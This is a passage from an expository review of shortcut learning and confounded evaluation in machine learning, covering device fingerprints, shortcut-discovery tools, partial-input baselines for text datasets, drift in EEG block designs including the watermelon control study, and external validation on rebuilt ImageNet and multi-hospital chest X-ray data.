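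Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training roughly halved the influence of JPEG settings on one network's predictions and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy on sketches of the same classes rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to camera traces, because these alterations also make colour and fine texture less useful to the network.

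In medical imaging, an individual machine can leave a trace in its images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound they produce. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images taken with two devices of the same model. The images came from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. Even after the researchers had corrected the artefacts they knew about, a network identified the device with an AUC of 1.0. It still reached 0.98 from patches of 3 mm by 3 mm when it had images at several wavelengths. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

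Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on data with a chosen correlation between device and disease. If half the people are ill and each device scans half the people, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people scanned on one device are ill, against 37.5% on the other. Classifiers trained at that level already showed bias. At a correlation of 0.5, the classifier did well only on test data with an equally strong or stronger correlation in the same direction, and its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. When the correlation in the training data was perfect, the classifier predicted from the device alone. Classifiers trained without any correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets, even though their early layers still encoded the device.

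In a small study, device and disease can easily be correlated by chance. If 20 of 40 people are ill and each of two devices scans 20 people chosen at random, a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, will arise about 11% of the time. The two devices were different versions of the same model, though, so the fingerprint may partly reflect the version and not the individual machine.

### What a search tool can find, and how to test it

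All these experiments began with a suspected cue. Finding an unsuspected one is harder, and the training data alone are generally not enough. Alavi (2026) explains in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal processes can generate identical training data but differ in which feature stays reliable in other data. In the pictures of stars and moons, for example, nothing in the training data shows whether the label depends on shape or position. A search tool therefore needs more information, such as a person's judgement, a record of the suspected attribute, or edits that leave the correct label unchanged.

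Planted cues are the fairest test of tools that search for shortcuts because researchers know which cues they planted. They can count the cues a tool misses and the harmless features it flags. If a tool finds nothing in natural data, there may be no shortcut, or the tool may have missed one.

Success on planted cues may not carry over to natural quirks. A planted cue usually matches the label almost perfectly, is simple to describe, and can be removed without changing anything else. Natural quirks can be much fainter. Stojnić and colleagues measured a natural Cramér's V of only 0.047 between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes. Natural quirks can also cover the whole image, as the device fingerprints do, or overlap with the intended signal.

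### Heatmaps

Some tools start from heatmaps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps for a whole dataset and clusters them. A person then looks through the clusters, instead of every heatmap, for suspicious patterns, such as a group of images in which the network relies on a corner. The person still has to judge which patterns are shortcuts.

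Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate more of that judgement by comparing three networks. The first is the network being audited. The second, a reference network, is trained for the same task on balanced data, and the third is trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. For each image, they divide the three heatmaps into grid cells and rank the cells. After subtracting what the reference network explains, they measure how much the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same cells. Strong agreement suggests a shortcut. Because a network may use different shortcuts on different images, they also group images with similar patterns.

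The researchers tested the method on five datasets with deliberately biased training sets. In one set of celebrity photographs, 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men. In pathology images, the planted link was between the label and the medical centre. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups was 24 to 42 percentage points for the audited networks and 3 to 28 points for the reference networks. The researchers then used the error rate of each image group to rank new images by risk. For every dataset and network design, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

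That result shows that the groups predict errors, but not that the highlighted regions cause them. Covering the regions tests this more directly. In all but one combination of dataset and network, accuracy fell more when Achara and colleagues covered the regions that their method linked to the intended task than when they covered random regions. Covering the supposed shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but had no consistent effect on the gap between subgroups. The evidence that the method locates the intended signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it locates the shortcut. The method also needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it cannot find shortcuts that nobody suspects yet.

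Even an accurate heatmap shows only which part of an image a network relies on, not which feature of that part it uses. In the photoacoustic study, the heatmaps moved from the central tissue towards the area above the skin and an arc of device noise as the correlation grew, which would have alerted a careful reader. But a small patch of tissue is also enough to identify the device, so a heatmap centred on the tissue would look reassuring even if the network were using the device's fingerprint there. Similarly, JPEG traces cover a bird as well as its background, so a heatmap centred on the bird would not rule out that the network is using them.

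### Proposing candidates and editing them out

An edit can test what a heatmap cannot. If a pattern matters to a classifier, removing the pattern while keeping the meaning should change the prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automated search for text classifiers on this principle:

1. A language model reads samples of the training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false for any text.
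2. The program keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. For each remaining pattern, it checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their correct label, and a different language model checks the result. The pattern counts as a shortcut if its removal clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

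Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a classifier must label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The search produced ten patterns. For example, pairs that share many words are more often implications, and pairs that contain negation are more often contradictions. The final step confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by 10.

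Nine out of ten candidates passed the final step, but nobody knows what share of BERT's shortcuts the tool found. A collection of online comments provides a partial check, because people had labelled mentions of eight demographic groups. The tool found patterns for six of them and missed "male" and "female". On MNLI, the tool rediscovered biases that researchers had already documented. The language model proposing the patterns may have been trained on their papers, so a newly planted cue would be a harder test.

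To test for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews, where words such as "excellent" predict the label because they express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The tool correctly confirmed none of the five candidates in one collection or the eight in another, though they tested only one classifier, trained once.

Training that discounted the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test in which shared words often mislead. The tool cannot detect a shortcut that cannot be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. Removing a pattern may also change other things in the text, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the pattern itself.

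Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for a classifier's shortcuts by editing images. It tries changes such as a new background and compares their effect on the classifier's output with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant. It then retrains the classifier on edited images in which the shortcuts it found no longer predict the label, and searches again.

The order in which shortcuts are removed matters, because removing a weaker one first can cause new errors. In Alavi's simplified model, each feature has a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is how often it matches the label in training. The weight is added when the feature points to the correct label and subtracted when it doesn't, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the intended feature matches 85% of the time (weight 1.7), the background 90% (2.2) and a watermark 80% (1.4). On an image where only the background misleads,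 the total is 1.7 + 1.4 − 2.2 = 0.9, so the classifier is right. Removing only the watermark shortcut changes the total to 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5, so the classifier is wrong. Removing the background shortcut first avoids this, because the intended feature has a larger weight than the watermark.

In simulations of this model, the search found the shortcuts in order of strength in 94% to 98% of cases. Alavi also planted four cues in photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A version of the search that needs less computation stops when no single edit changes a prediction. In the experiment, it stopped too early because two shortcuts together outweighed the intended feature, although neither did so alone.

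Faulty edits are another danger, because if an edit changes the animal but keeps the old label, retraining teaches the classifier to rely less on the intended feature. In the example above, with the background shortcut removed, about 7% of edits can have this error before the watermark can outweigh the intended feature. Researchers can make exact edits to images they built themselves, but for natural photographs they usually need an image generator. With generated edits, PEEL improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks, but it did worse than with exact edits.

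### Warning signs in the model itself

Some methods try to predict failure without naming a cue or using data from elsewhere. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, examine the last layer before a network's output. Each image is a point there, and the images of one class form a cloud. The method measures how easy the clouds are to separate by finding the number of dimensions N in which a random projection leaves them linearly separable at least half the time:

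N = P·D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds, R their effective radius, and Ψ a measure between 0 and 1 that is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. A low D makes the training classes easier to separate. But among networks with similar test accuracy, Chou and colleagues found that low D and low Ψ were associated with worse performance on new classes. They suggest that such networks rely on too few features.

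They then compared older and newer versions of published ImageNet networks on nine other image collections, training a new final layer for each collection. The newer versions were all more accurate on ImageNet. D and Ψ predicted the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while the paper reports 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. However, D and Ψ predicted that the older version would be better for every network but one. According to the paper's results, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%), so the geometry added little in this test. The test also involved recognising new classes rather than detecting shortcuts. Ordinary test accuracy was the better predictor on corrupted images of the original classes.

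*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) tested an early-warning method for use during training on networks given a planted cue. Small convolutional networks were trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a coloured pixel in the corner always indicated the correct answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together at first and separated later. Monin recorded nine quantities at each step, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes. A simple classifier used these measurements from the previous 100 steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 percentage points would open between the two accuracies within the next 200 steps.

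On new runs, the predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that knew only how long training had lasted. In runs where no gap opened, about 3% of the predictions were false alarms. The classifier needed recent history, because with only the current values of the nine quantities, its false-alarm rate was at least 75%. When Monin applied the same classifier to a fully connected network, it was right 58% of the time. A version that used only the network's confidence and uncertainty was right 65% of the time on that network.

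These figures exclude runs in which the gap opened within the first 500 steps, where a warning would have had little time to develop. Monin also needed images without the pixel to train the warning system, though not to use it. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut in their own data would therefore have to use a system trained on a different shortcut. Monin tested the system on a different network, but not on a different shortcut.

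## Taking the signal away: partial inputs and recordings with no signal

Partial-input baselines test a model without the information that the task should require. If the model still succeeds, something else in the dataset must predict the labels. These tests need no data from another source and often take only a few minutes of computing.

### One sentence out of two

MNLI tests natural language inference, the task of deciding how the second sentence of a pair, called the hypothesis, relates to the first. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer, since nobody can tell whether "the man is asleep" follows from a sentence they haven't read. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. trained models on the hypothesis alone. These models did substantially better than chance because the wording of the hypotheses was correlated with the labels, as Verma (2026) recounts in *What Does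 99% Accuracy Measure?*

A partial-input baseline can also score poorly when the dataset contains a shortcut. For example, a model given only one sentence from each MNLI pair could not use the link between shared words and implication, because counting shared words requires both sentences.

### A fake-news corpus with near-perfect scores

Verma audited ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. Its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the publisher determines the label.

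The first baseline received only each article's subject field. It classified every test article correctly, because the real articles have either "politicsNews" or "worldnews" as their subject and the fake ones have one of six others. This result invalidates any study that includes the subject field, but the field can't explain the high scores of models that read only the text.

Verma therefore discarded the field and removed two other leaks. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19% of the test articles had duplicates in the training set. The audit measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. Removing both leaks lowered the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981.

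Further tests showed that the remaining signal was easy to learn. The classifier reached 0.933 with 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, and 0.927 with headlines alone. It still reached 0.926 on the full text without the 1,000 most influential words, so no short list of words accounts for the result.

A signal can be easy to learn without being a shortcut, since a few hundred examples would also be enough to teach a classifier to tell French from German. But judging whether a news story is true usually requires evidence from outside the story, and the most influential words reflect publishing habits: "said" and the days of the week for Reuters, and "video" and "getty" (from photo credits) for the other outlets.

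Verma then tested the trained models on LIAR, a set of short political statements checked by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than labelling every statement real. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the ISOT articles, so the change of format may explain some of this failure.

Splitting ISOT so that the training and test articles had different subjects also revealed part of the problem. The best word-based classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 on a random split to 0.948. The language model DistilBERT did slightly better on the random split but fell further, to 0.871. Splitting the articles by date made almost no difference, probably because the publishers' styles had not changed.

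### Article length

An article's length alone can also reveal its label. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) trained the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa on this collection and reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. It then tested the model on a second Urdu collection, Notri-Fact, where both real and fake articles average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of these articles fake, although half were real.

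A model that treats long articles as fake would behave this way. A model trained on Notri-Fact, where length is a weak clue to whether an article is fake, reached an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind, so the two collections do share some useful signal.

Haroon also cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and retrained the model. F1 fell only to 0.922, which Haroon takes as evidence that length had inflated the original score only slightly. But length can still help the model tell real articles from fake ones, because many real articles have fewer than 50 words and are still shorter than a fake article cut to 50. Retraining also shows what a model can learn from the shortened text, which may differ from what the original model had learned. A classifier given only the word count would have directly measured how well length predicts the label, but none of Haroon's 13 experiments included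 one.

### Enough to predict the outcome, but not necessarily used

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the full model depends on it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* tested for both, using 33,158 claims before UK employment tribunals, each of which ended in a win, a loss or another outcome. The classifiers received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both texts from judgments written after the decision, so the wording could reveal the result.

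The best interpretable classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model marked 200 of them as revealing the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then compared four versions of the classifier by macro-F1, the average F1 across the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Version of the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained and tested with only the 200 marked phrases | 56.1 |
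| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.6 |

Always predicting a loss, the most common outcome, would score about 22. Law PhD students who had the same descriptions and summaries scored about 51, less than the classifier that had only the 200 phrases. These phrases are enough for a fairly good prediction, but removing them from the test texts lowered the full classifier's score by only 1.4 points.

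The exact figures depend on an unreliable list of phrases. When two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on 53%. One of the marked phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", names a type of claim, which is known before the hearing, so the score from the marked phrases may include some legitimate information. The other 4,800 phrases may include giveaways that the language model missed, so the score of 61.6 may still reflect some leakage.

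### Block design in brain recordings

Brain recordings allow a stricter test because researchers can record from something that has no brain response. This test followed a dispute over electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp.

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, while guessing would give 2.5%. Earlier studies they cited had distinguished at most 12 classes, with 29% accuracy.

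The experiment used a block design. Six people each viewed all 50 images of one class in succession, for half a second each, then a blank screen for 10 seconds, then the 50 images of the next class. The researchers assigned 80% of the images to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. If the assignment was random, about 95% of the test images would come immediately before or after a training image in the same block.

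EEG signals also drift as skin potentials and the person's mental state slowly change, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than recordings made minutes apart. Each class occupied a single 25-second block per person, so a network can classify a segment by when it was recorded, without detecting any response to the image. No split of one person's recording can remove this confounder, because holding out a whole block would leave no training examples of its class.

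In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues first reanalysed the original data. Some classifiers did well when given only a single time point, chosen at random, from each half-second segment. This suggests that they didn't need the sequence of activity that follows an image.

They then recorded six new people viewing the same images, once in single-class blocks and once in random order. With unfiltered recordings, accuracy was high for the single-class blocks but at chance for the random order. They then divided the labels differently, giving each block of the random-order recording its own arbitrary label. Each of these blocks contained images from many classes, so the labels indicated only when a segment was recorded. Classifiers still predicted the labels almost perfectly from the unfiltered data.

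Filtering out slow frequencies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Spampinato and colleagues had reported removing these frequencies from their data, but later told Li and colleagues that they had not. Li and colleagues ran the original code on the original data and got about 93% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 30% and 32% after they removed frequencies below 5, 10 or 14 hertz. On Li and colleagues' own filtered recordings, one network averaged 53.4% accuracy on the real classes in the block design and 53.3% on the arbitrary block labels.

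Spampinato and colleagues had also trained an image classifier to reproduce numerical codes derived from the EEG, and presented this as a way to transfer human visual abilities to machines. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random ones and got equal or better results.

### The original researchers' reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) agreed that drift had inflated the original result but argued that most of the remaining accuracy was real. After they filtered the data to 55–95 hertz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%, both far above chance (2.5%). They thought drift was unlikely to explain these scores because activity at these frequencies changes quickly.

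They also tested the networks on recordings from the blank screens between blocks. If the networks recognised when a recording was made, they should label a blank-screen recording as the class shown just before or after it. The networks did so between 4.5% and 8.1% of the time, and chance was 5%. But they had learned only from responses to images, so they might have failed to match blank-screen recordings to the neighbouring classes even if they relied on drift.

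Palazzo and colleagues then repeated the random-order experiment. Accuracy on arbitrary block labels was at most 11.4% in their main analysis. It reached 19.6% when they used their own version of Li's network, with Li's frequency filter and a separate classifier for each person, still far below the 53.3% that Li and colleagues had found. They partly blamed the length of Li's recording sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original study. Tired participants might stop attending to the images, leaving mostly drift in the recordings. Li and colleagues had also trained a separate classifier for each person, whereas the original study pooled everyone's data, which makes drift less useful to a classifier because drift differs from person to person.

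The reply makes a good case that the amount of drift depends on the recording and the analysis. However, it doesn't show that the 48.8% comes from seeing the images, because in those data each class was still shown in a single period. When Palazzo and colleagues showed the images in random order, accuracy on the true classes was at chance. They argue that random presentation weakens the brain's response, which could be true, and chance accuracy doesn't prove that EEG contains no information about images. But showing that the networks detect this information would require above-chance accuracy on data where time doesn't reveal the class.

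### Decoding watermelons

In recordings from people, any response to the images is mixed with drift. To isolate the drift, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for over an hour (*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*). They divided the recordings into segments and labelled them as if the watermelons had taken part in three published experiments, on recognising images, emotions and the direction of a listener's attention.

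They did the same with EEG from ten people who had listened to speech in an unrelated study. These recordings contain brain activity, but it has nothing to do with the assigned labels. A simple neural network gave these accuracies:

| Assigned labels | Chance | Watermelons, random split | People, random split | Watermelons, blocks held out | People, blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 image classes | 2.5% | 88.8% | 69.8% | not possible | not possible |
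| 4 emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 74.4% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| 2 directions of attention | 50% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 59.3% |

In the random split, segments from the same continuous stretch of recording appear in both training and test data. Holding out whole stretches lowered accuracy to about chance. The 59.3% accuracy is somewhat above chance, but its standard error is 4.1 points.

Xu and colleagues describe the shortcut as two steps. Let x be a segment, z the stretch of recording it came from and y its label. When x contains no information about y beyond what z provides,

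p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | x), summed over all stretches z.

The network estimates which stretch of the recording the segment came from, p(z | x), and combines this with the label of each stretch, p(y | z). In a separate test of the first step, the network identified the correct stretch of watermelon recording 89% to 100% of the time.

When Xu and colleagues left 6 of the 40 image blocks out of training, the network assigned 79% of the watermelon segments from those blocks to a neighbouring block in the recording. Palazzo and colleagues had looked for the same pattern in their blank-screen recordings and found little of it. But their data were filtered, and a person's brain activity may change when the images stop, whereas nothing changes for a watermelon.

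Xu and colleagues also disputed that filtering solves the problem, because they got high accuracy in every frequency band. Fast brain rhythms can grow stronger and weaker over several hundred seconds, so even a signal without slow frequencies can reveal when it was recorded. These rhythms overlap in frequency with responses to images, so a filter can't remove one without the other.

The shortcut can produce convincing pictures too. Xu and colleagues trained an image generator on the watermelon recordings and the pictures paired with them. In a test with 50 possible classes, a generated picture matched the correct class 27% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

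The watermelon recordings show that drift is enough for high accuracy under this kind of split, but not how much any particular human study depended on it. Xu and colleagues note that many EEG studies avoid the problem. A model's errors can provide some evidence of whether it relied on drift. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used an EEG dataset in which people wrote each letter repeatedly in one block. It found that the model often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, even when the movements for writing them weren't especially similar. Drift would produce this pattern if people wrote the letters in alphabetical order.

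### Prompt type and recording length

Brain recordings also contain shortcuts unrelated to drift. KaraOne is a collection of EEG recordings of people imagining words or phonemes (single speech sounds). *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) reports that a classifier distinguished word prompts from phoneme prompts with a score of 0.84. A model can therefore seem to decode the content of imagined speech if one class contains more words than another. Classification during imagined speech was 2.9 percentage points above chance, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used only the seven phonemes.

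Length is a cue in brain recordings as well. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a test in which a model ranked the correct answer first 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with noise. The noise inputs had the same varying lengths as the real recordings. When all inputs were the same length, the scores fell to 5.1% with real MEG and 1.5% with noise, where chance was 0.05%. The real recordings therefore contained some useful signal, but most of the original score didn't depend on it. Noise still scored above chance, which suggests that fixing the length had not removed every shortcut.

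### Which talker a person is listening to

Auditory attention decoding uses brain recordings, such as EEG, to determine which of several talkers a person is listening to. It could let a hearing aid amplify the right voice. One approach reconstructs the rise and fall in loudness of the attended speech and finds the talker whose speech matches it best. Another predicts directly from the EEG whether the listener is attending to the left or the right. Reported accuracies for some of these classifiers are 95% to 97% from one second of EEG.

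In many experiments, however, the listener attends to the same side for a whole trial, so a classifier can get the right answer just by identifying the trial. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected new data without this block design for *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design in EEG recordings*. Neural networks did significantly worse on the new data than on earlier block-design data, while a linear model that reconstructs the speech performed similarly on both. Brain responses to the attended speech were also more consistent in the block-design data, so some of the networks' decline may be due to a weaker signal in the new data rather than the loss of the shortcut.

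Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, changed only the split, which leaves the brain responses as they were. They ran three recent direct classifiers in two ways. In the first, they trained on the beginning of each trial and tested on its last 10%. In the second, the test trials and the speech in them were both new to the classifier. These are the ranges across the three classifiers with one second of EEG:

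| Dataset | Tested on the end of training trials | Tested on new trials and speech |
|---|---|---|
| DTU | 66.5–74.5% | 50.8–54.5% |
| ESAA | 85.4–91.6% | 56.0–59.8% |
| KUL-255 | 98.5–99.4% | 40.8–47.1% |
| Fuglsang'20 | 82.7–88.6% | 67.1–70.5% |

On new trials, the classifiers were barely more accurate with five seconds of recording than with one. A classifier that detects attention should do better with longer recordings, because they contain more evidence. Alavi and Williamson suggest that the higher scores on Fuglsang'20 could come from brain activity related to attention or from eye movements towards the talker.

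Test data can overlap with training data in two ways. Segments of the same trial can appear in both, or the listener can hear the same story in a training trial and a test trial. Alavi and Williamson measured the two effects separately. For two of their earlier decoders, splitting segments within trials raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points compared with holding out whole trials. For four other models, letting test stories also appear in training trials raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Those four models compare the EEG with the candidate speech, so this result doesn't show how much a direct classifier might gain from repeated stories.

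The widely used NJU dataset served as an accidental control. Alavi and Williamson found that its EEG didn't line up with its audio at any time offset, so a decoder could not succeed by matching brain activity to speech. One of their earlier decoders still scored 86.0% on it with the within-trial split, but only 54.5% when they held out whole trials.

Their new decoder, CoupleFlow, compares how the EEG and each talker's speech vary over time. If the processed EEG doesn't vary, every talker gets the same score. They also tested it with EEG from a different trial by the same listener, which keeps the candidate voices but removes the matching brain response. Accuracy was then between 49.7% and 50.5% for segments of up to 10 seconds. With the correct EEG and five-second segments, it was between 63.6% and 79.6% on six two-talker datasets. These scores are much lower than those reported for direct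 classifiers, but they do depend on the brain's response to the speech.

A control like this works only if it removes the signal. In another test, Alavi and Williamson gave the decoder recordings from just before each sound, when the brain could not yet have responded to it. Accuracy fell to 53.8% on one EEG dataset and 61.6% on another, but was still 82.3% on an MEG dataset. They suspect that the synthetic speech in the MEG experiment had such a regular rhythm that the brain's response to earlier sounds helped to predict the next ones.

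## Tests on data from another source

Watermelon recordings and partial-input baselines show that a quirk can predict the labels, but they don't measure how well a model would do without it. Researchers test that on new data. External validation and leave-one-source-out tests use data from other sources, where the quirk may be absent. Researchers can also build a fresh test set by repeating the original collection procedure to gather new examples.

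A new test set collected by the same procedure as the old one mainly shows whether researchers have overused the old one. It usually has the same quirks, because the procedure tends to reproduce them. In the two-hospital example, new scans from A and B would not expose the shortcut. Scans taken at a later date would not expose it either, unless the hospitals had changed.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

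Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, as the original researchers had, chose ones uploaded in a similar period, and had online workers check the labels under the original instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The most accurate model on the original ImageNet test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one.

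The drop was too large to be chance, which moves a score by only about a point with 10,000 new images. It also didn't fit the pattern expected from overuse of the old test set, a more plausible cause. If years of tuning had fitted models to those particular images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model with 60% fell to 46.4% and one with 80% fell to 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. These results don't rule out a kind of overuse that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

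The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new images. For each image, Recht and colleagues had recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked the image as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different rules for this frequency:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
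|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Accept only images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Harder images could also explain why the ranking held. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a classifier of skill s gets an image of difficulty d right with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When difficulty rises from 0 to 0.4, the accuracy of a classifier of skill 1 falls from 84% to 73%, and that of a classifier of skill 0.5 falls from 69% to 54%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses less accuracy.

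The matched set should have been about as easy as the original, since its selection frequencies were slightly higher. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder. The paper compares the matching to choosing coins. Suppose one pile holds coins that always land heads, and a second pile holds fair coins. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as the first pile, but on new flips they will land heads half the time. Similarly, only about ten workers had rated each photograph, so some poor examples from Flickr got high ratings by luck.

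In a simplified version of this process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest has that of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If α and β are both 2, this share is 71% with ten workers per image and 91% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. About 70% of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from an unintentionally harder test. Images that are harder for models are not necessarily harder for people, however. In a small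 experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on the new images that were hardest for models as on the old images.

### Chest X-rays from a third hospital

Zech and colleagues tested the two-hospital example on real data, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

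The network ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital, where its AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The lower score in Indiana therefore does not show a loss of skill. The pooled score was higher because ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's also raised it.

The network could easily have learned to tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but removing them would not have been enough to hide which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

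To test whether unequal disease rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every cohort but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below shows the results of the formula for sorting by hospital alone, using each cohort's hospital rates.

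| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. Unequal rates raised the internal score by up to 0.16, while the Indiana scores fell. However, the Indiana scores depend on only 39 cases of pneumonia and are uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse elsewhere.

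### Every positive case from one source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the source of an image perfectly predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied the effect in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and about 112,000 negative images from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

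DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Valencia data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. Within that region, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

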